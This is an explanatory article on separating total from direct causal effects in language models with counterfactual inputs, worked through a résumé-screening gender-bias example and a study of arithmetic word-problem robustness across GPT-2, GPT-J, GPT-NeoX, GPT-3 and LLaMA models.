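# Separating Direct from Total Causal Effects in Language Models with Counterfactual Inputs

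## What are total and direct effects?

The total effect of a cause is the whole change in an outcome when the cause changes. The direct effect is the part of that change that bypasses a named intermediate step. These are the two basic quantities of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for separating the routes by which one variable influences another. Epidemiologists worked out the modern definitions in the early 1990s, for exposures such as smoking. Researchers now also apply them to language models, the programs that write or score text by assigning probabilities to words. They run the model on an original text and on a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in a chosen attribute and ideally in nothing else, and compare the outputs.

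An attribute can affect a model's output along more than one path, and a single comparison may not separate them. Suppose a company has a language model score job applications from 0 to 100. An applicant's gender might change the score because the model responds differently to a woman's name than to a man's. It might also change the score through work history, because women's and men's careers differ on average and the model responds to those differences. The distinction matters legally because a US employer may be able to justify a disparity that arises through job-related qualifications, but not one that arises through stand-ins for group membership such as name or address (Yu, Park and Moon, *PopResume*, 2026). When researchers cannot change one path alone, they often estimate the total effect and subtract the direct effect from it, so they need exact definitions of both.

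### A causal graph of a hiring decision

A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. In the hiring example, the nodes are the applicant's gender A, the work history M and the model's score Y. One arrow runs directly from A to Y, and an indirect path runs from A to M to Y. Work history is therefore a mediator, a variable that the attribute changes and that in turn changes the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any node between an input and an output, including parts of the network itself.

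Only text reaches the model, so gender can affect the score only through words on the page. The straight arrow, or direct effect, therefore runs through signs of gender that the researcher has left out of the mediator, such as a first name or a pronoun. Studies differ in which signs they leave out. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the name as a proxy for gender itself, so the direct effect includes the name's influence. Yu and colleagues list name and address among their mediators, along with education and work experience, so their indirect effect includes it. Both choices are valid, but a direct effect has no definite meaning until a study has named its mediators. Two studies with different mediators can report different direct effects for the same model without contradicting each other. In what follows, work history is the only mediator.

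An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Setting A to 1 is written do(A = 1). Setting a variable is different from observing it. For example, if the women in a set of job applications are younger than the men, comparing average scores mixes the effect of gender with the effect of age, which gender did not cause. Age is then a confounder. Intervening on A avoids this problem because it does not change age.

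A potential outcome is the value a variable would take under a given intervention, whether or not the intervention ever happens. Let A = 0 be the original value of the attribute, here a man, and A = 1 the changed value, a woman. Then Y(1) is the score an application would receive if A were set to 1. The mediator also has potential values. M(0) is the work history the application would have if A were set to 0, and M(1) is the history it would have if A were set to 1. Setting both variables gives Y(a, m), the score with the attribute at a and the history at m. Setting A to 1 and letting the history change in response gives Y(1, M(1)), which equals Y(1).

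### Three effects and the texts they require

Take one applicant, a male accountant with nine unbroken years of work. Assume that, had he been a woman, his record would have shown a two-year break. (The applicant and all the scores below are invented for illustration.)

The total effect is the change in output when the attribute changes and everything downstream of it responds:

TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

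The controlled direct effect is the change in output when the attribute changes while the mediator stays at one value m, which the researcher picks:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

The natural direct effect is the change in output when the attribute changes while the mediator keeps the value it had before the change:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Each formula amounts to an instruction about which two résumés to feed to the model.

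| Effect | First résumé | Second résumé | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Man's name, nine unbroken years | Woman's name, two-year break | 70, then 58 | −12 |
| Natural direct effect | Man's name, nine unbroken years | Woman's name, nine unbroken years | 70, then 66 | −4 |
| Controlled direct effect at "two-year break" | Man's name, two-year break | Woman's name, two-year break | 64, then 58 | −6 |

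For this applicant, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at "unbroken", since that is the history he has. The two can differ over a group, because the controlled direct effect is calculated with the same history for everyone and the natural direct effect with each person's own. Suppose 80% of the men have unbroken records, 20% have a two-year break, and the scores in the table hold for all of them. The average natural direct effect is then 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−6) = −4.4, which is the average of the controlled direct effects weighted by how common each history is among the men.

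The natural direct effect can even be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Judea Pearl (2001) imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, because the drug gives him headaches. The drug works only with aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero because it holds his aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug then does nothing. If his aspirin is instead fixed at some positive dose, the controlled direct effect is not zero. Pearl calls the controlled effect "prescriptive" because it concerns a level that somebody imposes, and the natural effect "descriptive" because it uses the levels that people would reach by themselves.

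Pearl had already used hiring as an example. He quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. Pearl interprets this as a natural direct effect. With men as the baseline, the effect is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers were told to "treat males' applications as though they were females'".

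Studies that send a model identical résumés under different names, such as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, build this pair of texts. Measuring a total effect requires a more heavily edited text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes CV screening, produces such texts from a structural causal model, which consists of a causal graph and an equation for each variable that computes it from its causes and a noise term. The method gives the chosen concept a new value, keeps all the noise terms the same, and recomputes every concept downstream. A language model then writes a text that matches the new values. The noise terms include a template taken from real text and a persona for the writer, so the second document keeps the first one's background but reflects the consequences of the change throughout.

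### The nested counterfactual

The natural direct effect contains the term Y(1, M(0)), a nested counterfactual. It is the output when the attribute A is 1 and the mediator M has the value it would take if A were 0. For a treatment with two values, Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, counts four combinations of this form and calls the two mixed ones, Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)), "cross-world".

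The idea comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that statistically adjusting for the mediator, the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. They also showed that randomising the exposure does not separate the direct from the indirect effect without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person goes through both conditions. They called the natural direct effect the "pure" direct effect. Pearl kept the definition but renamed the effect, according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), to stress that the mediator varies naturally from person to person. At the time, social scientists' methods for tracing effects along paths covered only linear equations, in which the direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. Pearl extended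 these methods to systems where the direct effect varies with the mediator.

Nobody can observe a nested counterfactual for a person. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, illustrate why with a trial in which smoking may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. The nested term is the outcome for someone who smokes but has the blood pressure he would have had as a non-smoker. To observe it, an experimenter would have to make him stop smoking, record his blood pressure, return him to his state before the experiment, make him smoke while holding his blood pressure at the recorded value, and then wait for the outcome. Returning him to his earlier state is impossible, especially if the outcome is death. The same problem arises for the job applicant, because he has lived only as a man and no experiment can give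 a woman that same life up to the day of the application.

Researchers who study people therefore infer the average natural direct effect from an assumption. In the simplest case, with no confounding, Pearl's formula is

NDE = Σ over m of (E(Y | A = 1, M = m) − E(Y | A = 0, M = m)) × P(M = m | A = 0)

where E stands for an average and P for a probability. This is the weighted average from the accountant example, with every part of it estimable from data. The formula holds only if the score a person would get with A = 1 and history m is statistically independent of the history that person would have with A = 0, if need be within groups that share the same background. That condition ties together two worlds that nobody can observe at once. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the assumption fails and the formula gives the wrong natural direct effect, while every prediction that one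 could test by intervening on the exposure and the mediator comes out right. No experiment on those variables would expose the error.

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, make the related point that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how somebody could carry out the interventions in practice. Pearl's examples suggest a way to do this, which Robins and Richardson spell out with a nicotine-free cigarette. If nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke doesn't affect blood pressure, then we could observe the nested outcome in people who smoke the new cigarette. This approach splits the exposure into two components, one for each path, and changes one without the other. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) develop it in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*.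 It suits text unusually well because an editor can change one part of a document and leave the rest alone, such as the name on a résumé but not the section on past jobs.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

Measuring Y(1, M(0)) in a language model only requires running it on another input, with a woman's name above the man's work history. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the "fundamental problem of causal inference", the impossibility of seeing one unit under two treatments, does not arise here. In their worked example, the unit is the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that", and they observe it under both treatments. The model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio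 of 13.1. A human recruiter might remember the first version of a résumé when scoring the second, but a fresh run of a fixed model retains nothing from earlier runs.

The edit is also unconfounded because the researcher decides which name goes on which résumé, so no hidden fact about the applicant can influence both the name and the score. The output can still vary by chance if the model picks its words at random. Toker and colleagues prevent this when generating their texts by setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. When outputs do vary, researchers can average over repeated runs.

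These advantages help more with the direct effect than with the total effect. In a trial with people, the total effect is easy to estimate, because researchers can randomise the exposure and compare outcomes. With text, the total effect is often harder to estimate than the direct effect, because it requires M(1), the career this applicant would have had as a woman. Running the scoring model can't supply that career, so it has to come from a theory of the labour market or from data about it. Toker and colleagues write their own theory as a set of equations. Their counterfactuals are exact under those equations, but they call them "silver" rather than gold because the world the equations describe is synthetic. Yu and colleagues use US population surveys to build 60,800 résumés in five occupations, and they estimate group averages instead of one person's alternative career. They still need assumptions,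 for instance that a first name depends only on gender and age. With either approach, the total effect can be wrong about the real world even when every score is correct.

Direct effects are also harder to isolate in text because a document's attributes can't be changed independently. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes an attempt to hide gender in résumés by deleting names, email addresses and web links, then words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then hobbies, then whatever other features best predicted gender. Deleting more text risks removing more job-relevant content. "Waitress", for example, both indicates gender and records work history, so changing it alters both the attribute and the mediator. The nurse example has the same flaw, since replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender and also deletes the occupation. Even swapping one name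 for another changes the wording, and Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every such edit is a "compound treatment", a change of attribute bundled with a change of wording.

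## What is left when one effect is subtracted from another?

The definitions of the total and direct effects determine exactly what remains after a subtraction. Taking the natural direct effect from the total effect gives

TE − NDE = (Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))) − (Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))) = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The original output, Y(0, M(0)), appears in both effects and cancels. The remainder is the total indirect effect (TIE), the change in output when the mediator moves to its new value and the attribute already has its new value. For the accountant in the previous section, a woman's résumé scored 58 with a two-year break and 66 with nine unbroken years. The TIE is therefore 58 − 66 = −8, which equals the total effect (−12) minus the direct effect (−4).

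A researcher could also measure the mediator's path by leaving the man's name in place and changing only his work history. This is the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the accountant it is 64 − 70 = −6. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves the total direct effect (TDE), the change in output when the attribute changes and the mediator already has its new value:

TE − PIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))

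This is 58 − 64 = −6. The direct and indirect effects of gender on the accountant's score are therefore either −4 and −8 or −6 and −6, depending on which effect the researcher measured and which they calculated by subtraction.

Both identities assume that Y(1) equals Y(1, M(1)), which *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the composition assumption. With text, this holds trivially because both terms refer to the same document.

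### A worked example with four texts

The accountant's two direct effects are fairly close. They can be much further apart. Suppose a model outputs the probability that it would reject an applicant, and gives these (invented) values for four versions of one résumé:

| | Unbroken record (M = 0) | Two-year break (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name (A = 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Woman's name (A = 1) | 0.30 | 0.80 |

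The applicant is a man with an unbroken record who would have had a break as a woman, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. The five effects are then:

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.80 − 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Natural direct effect | 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total indirect effect | 0.80 − 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.40 − 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total direct effect | 0.80 − 0.40 | 0.40 |

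The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect each change one thing in the original résumé. Together they come to 0.30, which is only half of the total effect. The other half is interaction, the part of a joint effect that neither cause produces alone:

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.30

A break raises the probability of rejection by 0.20 for a man and by 0.50 for a woman. The extra 0.30 requires both the woman's name and the break.

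In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed reporting this term separately. For a mediator that is either 0 or 1, Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, gives VanderWeele's three-way decomposition in a form equivalent to

TE = NDE + PIE + (Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)) × (M(1) − M(0))

In the example, 0.60 = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30. The interaction term is zero for anyone whose mediator the attribute doesn't change, because its final factor, M(1) − M(0), is then zero. The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction term, and the total direct effect is the natural direct effect plus the interaction term. Subtracting either the natural direct effect or the pure indirect effect from the total effect therefore leaves a remainder that includes the interaction.

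Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, even though the drug works. Subtracting the natural direct effect from the total effect attributes everything to the path through the proteins, while subtracting the pure indirect effect attributes everything to the direct path. Both calculations are correct, but neither one alone shows that the drug needs the proteins.

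Interaction can also be negative. It would be for a model that rejects applicants whose résumé has a woman's name or a career break, and accepts everyone else. Changing the name, adding a break, or doing both would each move the probability of rejection from 0 to 1. The total effect, the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect are therefore all 1, so the interaction is −1. A researcher who subtracted the natural direct effect from the total effect would get zero for the path through work history, even though a break alone is enough to get a man rejected.

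### Two quantities with one name

"Natural indirect effect" can mean either indirect effect, so a reader comparing two studies has to check the formula each one uses. Pearl defined it with the attribute at its original value, which makes it the pure indirect effect, 0.20 in the example. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* defines it with the attribute at its new value, which makes it the total indirect effect, 0.50. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses the same definition but mentions Pearl's as an alternative.

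The two quantities are also useful for different practical questions. If gender no longer affected work history but the names stayed on the résumés, the applicant, as a woman, would have an unbroken record. Her probability of rejection would fall from 0.80 to 0.30, and the total indirect effect measures that fall. Pearl illustrates the pure indirect effect with a law that forbids employers to ask about gender. If employers have no other sign of it, any preference that remains comes from the indirect effect. In the example this effect is 0.20, provided that the model treats an application with no name as it would treat a man's.

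### When all versions agree

Without interaction, the choice between these versions makes no difference. Lee illustrates this with a pair of linear equations. Without background variables, and with simpler letters for the coefficients, they are

M = c₀ + c₁A + noise

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M + b₃AM + noise

The coefficient c₁ is the effect of the attribute on the mediator, and b₃ is the interaction. Substituting the first equation into the second and averaging out the noise gives:

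| Effect | With interaction | When b₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect | b₁ + b₃c₀ | b₁ |
| Total direct effect | b₁ + b₃(c₀ + c₁) | b₁ |
| Controlled direct effect at m | b₁ + b₃m | b₁ |
| Pure indirect effect | b₂c₁ | b₂c₁ |
| Total indirect effect | (b₂ + b₃)c₁ | b₂c₁ |
| Total effect | b₁ + b₂c₁ + b₃(c₀ + c₁) | b₁ + b₂c₁ |

When b₃ is zero, there is one direct effect and one indirect effect, and they add up to the total. Subtracting the direct effect from the total then gives the same indirect effect as multiplying b₂ by c₁. The standard Baron–Kenny method, as Lee points out, leaves out the interaction term, so its users would never notice a difference between the versions. The four résumés fit the same equations with c₀ = 0, c₁ = 1, b₀ = 0.20, b₁ = 0.10, b₂ = 0.20 and b₃ = 0.30. Setting b₃ to zero would lower the rejection probability for the woman with a break from 0.80 to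 0.50.

Pearl's general rule is that the total effect of going from 0 to 1 equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from 1 to 0. In the example, the reverse change gives the woman with a break the unbroken record she would have had as a man, which lowers the probability by 0.50. The total effect is therefore 0.10 − (−0.50) = 0.60. In a linear model without interaction, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

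There is little reason to expect b₃ to be zero in a language model, because the model converts internal scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function. Even effects that add up in the scores will usually not add up in the probabilities. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* points out that, for a binary outcome, one can also split the risk ratio into a direct ratio times an indirect ratio. In the example, the total ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4, which is 1.5 for the natural direct effect times about 2.67 for the total indirect effect. If the woman with a break had a rejection probability of 0.60, there would be no interaction on the ratio scale, because the direct ratio of 1.5 times the indirect ratio of 2 would equal the total ratio, 0.60/0.20 = 3. On the difference scale, there would still be an interaction of 0.10.

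### Why a controlled direct effect does not work

The controlled direct effect is often the easiest direct effect to measure, since the researcher picks one value of the mediator for everyone, but subtracting it from the total effect does not generally leave an indirect effect. Suppose the four probabilities above hold for a whole group of men, of whom 20% have a career break and 50% would have had one as women. Their average rejection probability is 0.24 as men and would be 0.55 as women, so the total effect is 0.31. The total indirect effect is 0.15 and the pure indirect effect is 0.06. Subtracting the controlled direct effect at "unbroken", which is 0.10, from the total effect leaves 0.21. Subtracting the one at "two-year break", which is 0.40, leaves −0.09. Neither remainder matches an indirect effect, and the second is negative although both indirect effects are positive.

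To see where the error comes from, suppose a male applicant has a break in his work history and would also have had one as a woman. Gender does not affect his work history, so there is no indirect effect. His total effect is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Subtracting the controlled direct effect at "unbroken" still leaves 0.30, all of it interaction between gender and a break that gender did not cause. The natural direct effect uses the history he actually has, so subtracting it leaves zero.

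A researcher also cannot avoid subtraction by measuring a "controlled indirect effect". Pearl explains that holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect path, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct path. Lee adds that no definition of a controlled indirect effect is generally accepted.

Epidemiologists have shown that good experimental control doesn't make subtraction reliable. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* describes a hypothetical population with no confounding and with nobody who responds only to the exposure and the mediator together. The total effect is a risk difference of 0.5646, and the direct effect is 0.3793 at either level of the mediator. Subtraction leaves the true indirect effect, 0.1853, because the example excludes that kind of joint response. Without such restrictions, the direct effect need not even be part of the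 total effect.

### Where the interaction belongs

Statisticians disagree about how to classify interaction. For the man who would have a break either way, VanderWeele's three-way decomposition gives an interaction term of zero because his mediator doesn't change, so the whole 0.40 counts as natural direct effect. Lee finds this inappropriate because gender and the break clearly interact in such a person's score. Lee prefers a decomposition that gives a direct effect of 0.10, measured with no break, an indirect effect of zero and an interaction of 0.30. VanderWeele's later four-way decomposition also separates this 0.30 from the direct effect, and it has another term for the interaction that arises when the attribute changes the mediator.

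Lee prefers to split a total effect into a total direct effect and a pure indirect effect, because the pure indirect effect contains no interaction. But in the four-résumé example, the interaction occurs only because gender changed the work history, so it is also reasonable to count it as part of the indirect effect through work history. Lee also acknowledges that the preference reverses if one swaps the treatment and control. That weakens Lee's argument in text experiments, where either version of a pair could often serve as the original. Reporting the interaction separately avoids this choice but requires all four outputs.

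### What a text experiment guarantees

The identities hold by definition, but estimating their terms requires assumptions. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) examines five types of potential outcome and shows that different effects require different assumptions, which in several common cases are weaker than researchers usually state. Estimating a total effect, for example, requires no assumption about what else influences the mediator. For an experiment on text, the main assumptions are consistency, positivity and no confounding.

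Consistency means that the output observed for a text with attribute a and mediator m is the potential outcome Y(a, m). This holds by design when the exact document is specified and the model is fixed and deterministic. But "woman with a two-year break" describes many documents. If the model scores two women's names differently, Y(1, m) has no single value until the researcher chooses one name or averages over a list.

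Positivity means that every combination of attribute and mediator in the formula can occur. The résumé experiment satisfies it by design, because an editor can put any name above any work history. Positivity is harder to satisfy for other attributes. Changing a question's meaning usually changes its words too, and there may be no text with the new words and the old meaning. If no such text exists, more data will not help, because the model cannot be run on the input the formula requires.

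There is no confounding when nothing outside the analysis influences any two of the attribute, the mediator and the output. A researcher who assigns both the name and the work history meets this condition for the score, but not for M(1). If M(1) is estimated from employment data, an unmeasured cause of both gender balance and career breaks in the sample will bias the estimate.

Another difficulty arises when the attribute changes something that affects both the mediator and the output. Suppose gender also influences occupation, and occupation influences both career breaks and the score. The phrase "a woman with the career breaks she would have had as a man" does not specify her occupation. In studies of people, such a variable generally prevents researchers from estimating natural effects. In a text experiment, the researcher must choose which occupation to write, and that choice determines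 whether the path through occupation counts as direct. Under Pearl's definition, the mediator includes every intermediate variable, which settles the choice.

### What "direct" means in different studies

Studies of language models use different causal graphs, so "direct" can refer to influences that a researcher wants to keep or to remove. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the unwanted influence of wording on answers to arithmetic problems, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) does the same. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the wanted influence of meaning. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which studies systems that answer questions about images, uses it for a shortcut from the question to the answer that ignores the image.

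In the graphs for both the arithmetic problems and *Beyond Surface Structure*, a text affects the answer through its wording and through its content. Stolfo and colleagues call the wording path direct, while Han and colleagues call the content path direct. "Direct" is largely a label here, because neither path bypasses the other the way a name on a résumé bypasses work history.

The choice of which path to subtract still matters because the paths can interact. Han and colleagues identify their direct effect as a total direct effect, so a change in output that needs both new meaning and new wording counts as an effect of meaning. Niu and colleagues subtract a natural direct effect, so any effect that needs both the question and the image stays in the answer. The effect isolated by subtraction therefore depends on the graph the researcher drew beforehand.

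| Study | Meaning of "direct" | Wanted? | Effect to subtract | What the remainder represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Influence of wording | No | Wording | Arithmetic operations, as a rough comparison |
| Han and colleagues | Influence of meaning | Yes | Wording | Meaning, including its interaction with wording |
| Niu and colleagues | Influence of the question alone | No | Question alone | Influence that depends on the image, including its interaction with the question |

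## How was the comparison used on arithmetic word problems?

Arithmetic word problems suit a comparison of total and direct effects because a researcher can calculate how an edit changes the correct answer, and so can separate edits that should change a model's answer from those that should not. In a 2022 study, Stolfo and colleagues used such problems to test whether a model's answer depends on the calculation a problem requires or on incidental features of the text. They presented the study at the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Zhijing Jin, one of its two lead authors, classes the study as "behavioral interpretability" in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, meaning that it explains a model from its inputs and outputs without looking inside it.

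### The causal graph of a word problem

Stolfo and colleagues split a problem into a template T, which is a text with gaps, and operands N, the numbers that fill the gaps. In one of their examples, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The template specifies the operations O, which here are a single addition. It also has a surface form S, which is all the wording that doesn't affect the arithmetic, such as Mark's name and the mention of trees. Together, O and N determine the correct result G, which is 25.

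In the causal graph, arrows run from T to O and S, and from O and N to G. The wanted paths reach the model's answer Y through the correct result G, along T → O → G → Y for the operations and N → G → Y for the numbers. Any path that bypasses G is unwanted. The arrow S → Y represents the story's direct influence on the answer. The arrow N → Y represents any influence the numbers have other than through the result, perhaps because the model saw particular numbers often in training. The wanted paths are based on a simple picture in which people first work out which operations to use and then apply them to the numbers. The researchers offer this as a reasonable standard and do not claim to know how people actually reason.

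G is an odd mediator because the researcher calculates it. It appears nowhere in the text, and the researcher does not look for it inside the model. The arrow G → Y therefore means only that the model's answer varies with the correct answer.

### What an editor can and cannot change

An editor can replace the operands directly. Swapping the template for one that calls for the same operation in a different story changes the wording (S) but not the operation (O). But an editor can't change the operation without also changing the wording, because only the words express it. For example, replacing "plants 13 more" with "cuts down 13" changes both. Careful human editing could change each template as little as possible, though it would still change some words. Stolfo and colleagues describe this approach as the ideal, and other researchers had used it to change the sentiment of reviews.

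The comparison uses two effects that can be measured. Swapping in a template with a different operation gives the total effect of T, which flows through both S and O. Swapping in a template with the same operation gives the direct effect of S. If a model changes its answer much more often after the first kind of swap than after the second, the operations must influence its answer. The paper describes this comparison as a way to "get a sense of" the influence of O, not as an estimate of its size.

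The operands also influence the answer along two paths, and here the editor can block one of them by holding G fixed. Replacing 12 and 13 with 7 and 18 changes both numbers but leaves the sum at 25, so any change in the model's output must have come through N → Y. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, P′ the probabilities after it, and δ a measure of the distance between them. Then

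Total effect of N = average of δ(P, P′) over new operands

Direct effect of N = average of δ(P, P′) over new operands that give the same result

Unlike in the résumé example, some combinations of attribute and mediator are impossible here. For example, a problem whose operation is 31 + 9 cannot have 25 as its correct answer. Changing the operands but keeping the result leaves the mediator unchanged, so the total effect of that edit is also its direct effect. When the new operands change the result, only the total effect is measurable. The direct and total effects of N are therefore averages over different edits, and the same is true of the two template swaps. The identities for subtracting one effect from the other apply to a single edit, so subtracting these averages needs a separate justification.

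### One problem and its four partners

The table pairs the problem about Mark's trees with one other problem for each effect. These other problems are invented but modeled on the study's examples. Each text stops just before the answer, which the model supplies as the next word.

| Change | Text | Correct result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mark has 12 trees. If he plants 13 more, the number of trees he will have is | 25 | |
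| Operands, new result | Mark has 31 trees. If he plants 9 more, the number of trees he will have is | 40 | Total effect of N |
| Operands, same result | Mark has 7 trees. If he plants 18 more, the number of trees he will have is | 25 | Direct effect of N |
| Story and operation | A school has 12 buildings with 13 classrooms each. The number of classrooms is | 156 | Total effect of T |
| Story only | Jovana has 12 pounds of shells. If she collects 13 more, the number of pounds is | 25 | Direct effect of S |

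The last edit is much larger than a paraphrase. In one of the published pairs, a problem about a shop's order of T-shirts becomes one about friends buying roller coaster tickets, and the two share little except the multiplication 17 × 6. A model could fail on the second problem because it handles prices per ride badly, and that failure would count as an effect of surface form in the graph.

Two problems with the same result can still differ in difficulty. Another published pair, for example, replaces 13 × 10 with 65 × 2. Both give 130, but a model may be more accurate on one product than the other. The direct effect of N therefore includes ordinary weakness at arithmetic as well as any bias toward familiar numbers.

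### Two measures of change

Stolfo and colleagues used two versions of δ. The first, change of prediction, is 1 if the model's most probable answer differs between the two texts and 0 otherwise. Its average is the flip rate, the share of text pairs on which the answer changes.

A perfect model would have a flip rate of 0 when the result stays the same, which is called robustness, and a flip rate of 1 when the result changes, which is called sensitivity. A model needs both, because it can have either one without solving the problems. A model that answered 7 to every problem would be perfectly robust, since its answer would never flip. A model that gave an arbitrary new number for every new text would be highly sensitive but not robust, since its flip rate would be near 1 in both tests. Even good scores on both tests do not establish that the answers are right, because moving from one wrong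 answer to another also counts as a flip.

The second measure takes the correct answer into account. Let g be the correct result before the edit and g′ the correct result after it. The relative change in confidence (RCC) is

RCC = ½ × [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)]

The first fraction is large if the model gives the old result much less probability after the edit, and the second is large if it gives the new result much more. When the edit preserves the result, g′ equals g and the formula reduces to

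RCC = (P(g) − P′(g))² / (2 × P(g) × P′(g))

This is zero when the model is equally confident in the result both times, and it is never negative.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model answers Mark's problem with 20 and gives the correct result, 25, a probability of 0.10. With 7 and 18 trees, it answers 24 and gives 25 a probability of 0.08. With 31 and 9 trees, it answers 38, the probability of 25 drops to 0.001, and the probability of 40, the new correct result, rises from 0.001 to 0.08. The model is wrong all three times and changes its answer after both edits, so the flip rates are equal. But its probabilities follow the correct result, so the relative change in confidence is 0.025 for the edit that preserves the result and 89 for the one that changes it, a ratio of more than 3,500.

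### The experiment

Stolfo and colleagues took problems with a "How many…" question from three public collections, ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP, and turned each question into an unfinished statement. This gave them 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three. They used only whole numbers up to 300, partly so that each number would be a single token, the unit of text a model predicts. For each kind of edit, they generated 500 pairs per template for most models, but only 20 for the largest models because of cost.

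The comparison covered thirteen GPT-type models: five sizes of GPT-2, four models with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. It also included three sizes of Meta's LLaMA and Stanford's Alpaca, an instruction-trained variant of LLaMA. The confidence results for GPT-3 are approximate because OpenAI revealed only the 100 most probable next tokens. The confidence measure could not be used for the LLaMA models because they split numbers into digits.

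These models are now of historical interest. They also had to produce the answer as the very next token, without writing out any steps.

### The results

The smallest GPT-2 models responded little to any edit. The smallest one gave higher probabilities to round results such as 10, 20 and 30, as shown in a plot for sums up to 50. The mid-sized models responded more, but by about the same amount whether or not the edit changed the result.

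The measures disagreed for the two largest EleutherAI models, as they did in the invented example. The total effect of the operands on confidence was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Yet both models changed their answers almost as often when the result stayed the same as when it changed. For GPT-NeoX, the two flip rates differed by only 5.2 percentage points. Greater size had made these models' probabilities more sensitive without making their answers more robust.

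Davinci-003, the most advanced version of GPT-3 in the study, behaved very differently. Stolfo and colleagues report an 84% difference between the total and direct effects of the operands on its predictions, and a 76% difference for the template and the surface form. The direct effect of N on its answers was 0.17, so it still changed its answer on about one pair in six when it should not have. Given the 84% difference, the total effect of N must have been close to 1, the maximum for a flip rate.

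The Davinci models had the largest direct effects on confidence but small ones on predictions, which suggests that they usually gave the same answer with very different levels of confidence. Changing the story affected them at least as much as changing the numbers, whereas the models without instruction training were affected more by the numbers.

The cause of the improvement remained unclear. Among the LLaMA models, the gap between total and direct effects grew with size. But size alone cannot explain the improvement, because the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a gap of 9.0 points, wider than that of the much larger GPT-NeoX. Instruction training barely helped Alpaca, whose gap was 9.5 points. Both of its flip rates fell, so it became more robust by responding less to both kinds of change. It was trained on tasks such as writing emails, and the authors suggest that training on reasoning might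 help more.

Davinci-003 lost most of its robustness on problems with three operands. The direct effect of N on its answers rose from 0.17 to 0.87, meaning it changed its answer on 87% of pairs whose correct result was the same. A model that cannot do the arithmetic has no stable answer, so a high rate of changed answers may reflect that inability more than any reliance on particular numbers.

Two checks support the general approach. Accuracy on individual templates was positively correlated with the total effects on confidence (0.24 for N and 0.49 for T) and negatively correlated with the direct effects (−0.26 for N and −0.36 for S). Deleting the question from each problem made the total and direct effects about equal, as expected if the models were then guessing. One remaining weakness is that the problems were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

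### How newer models respond to rewording

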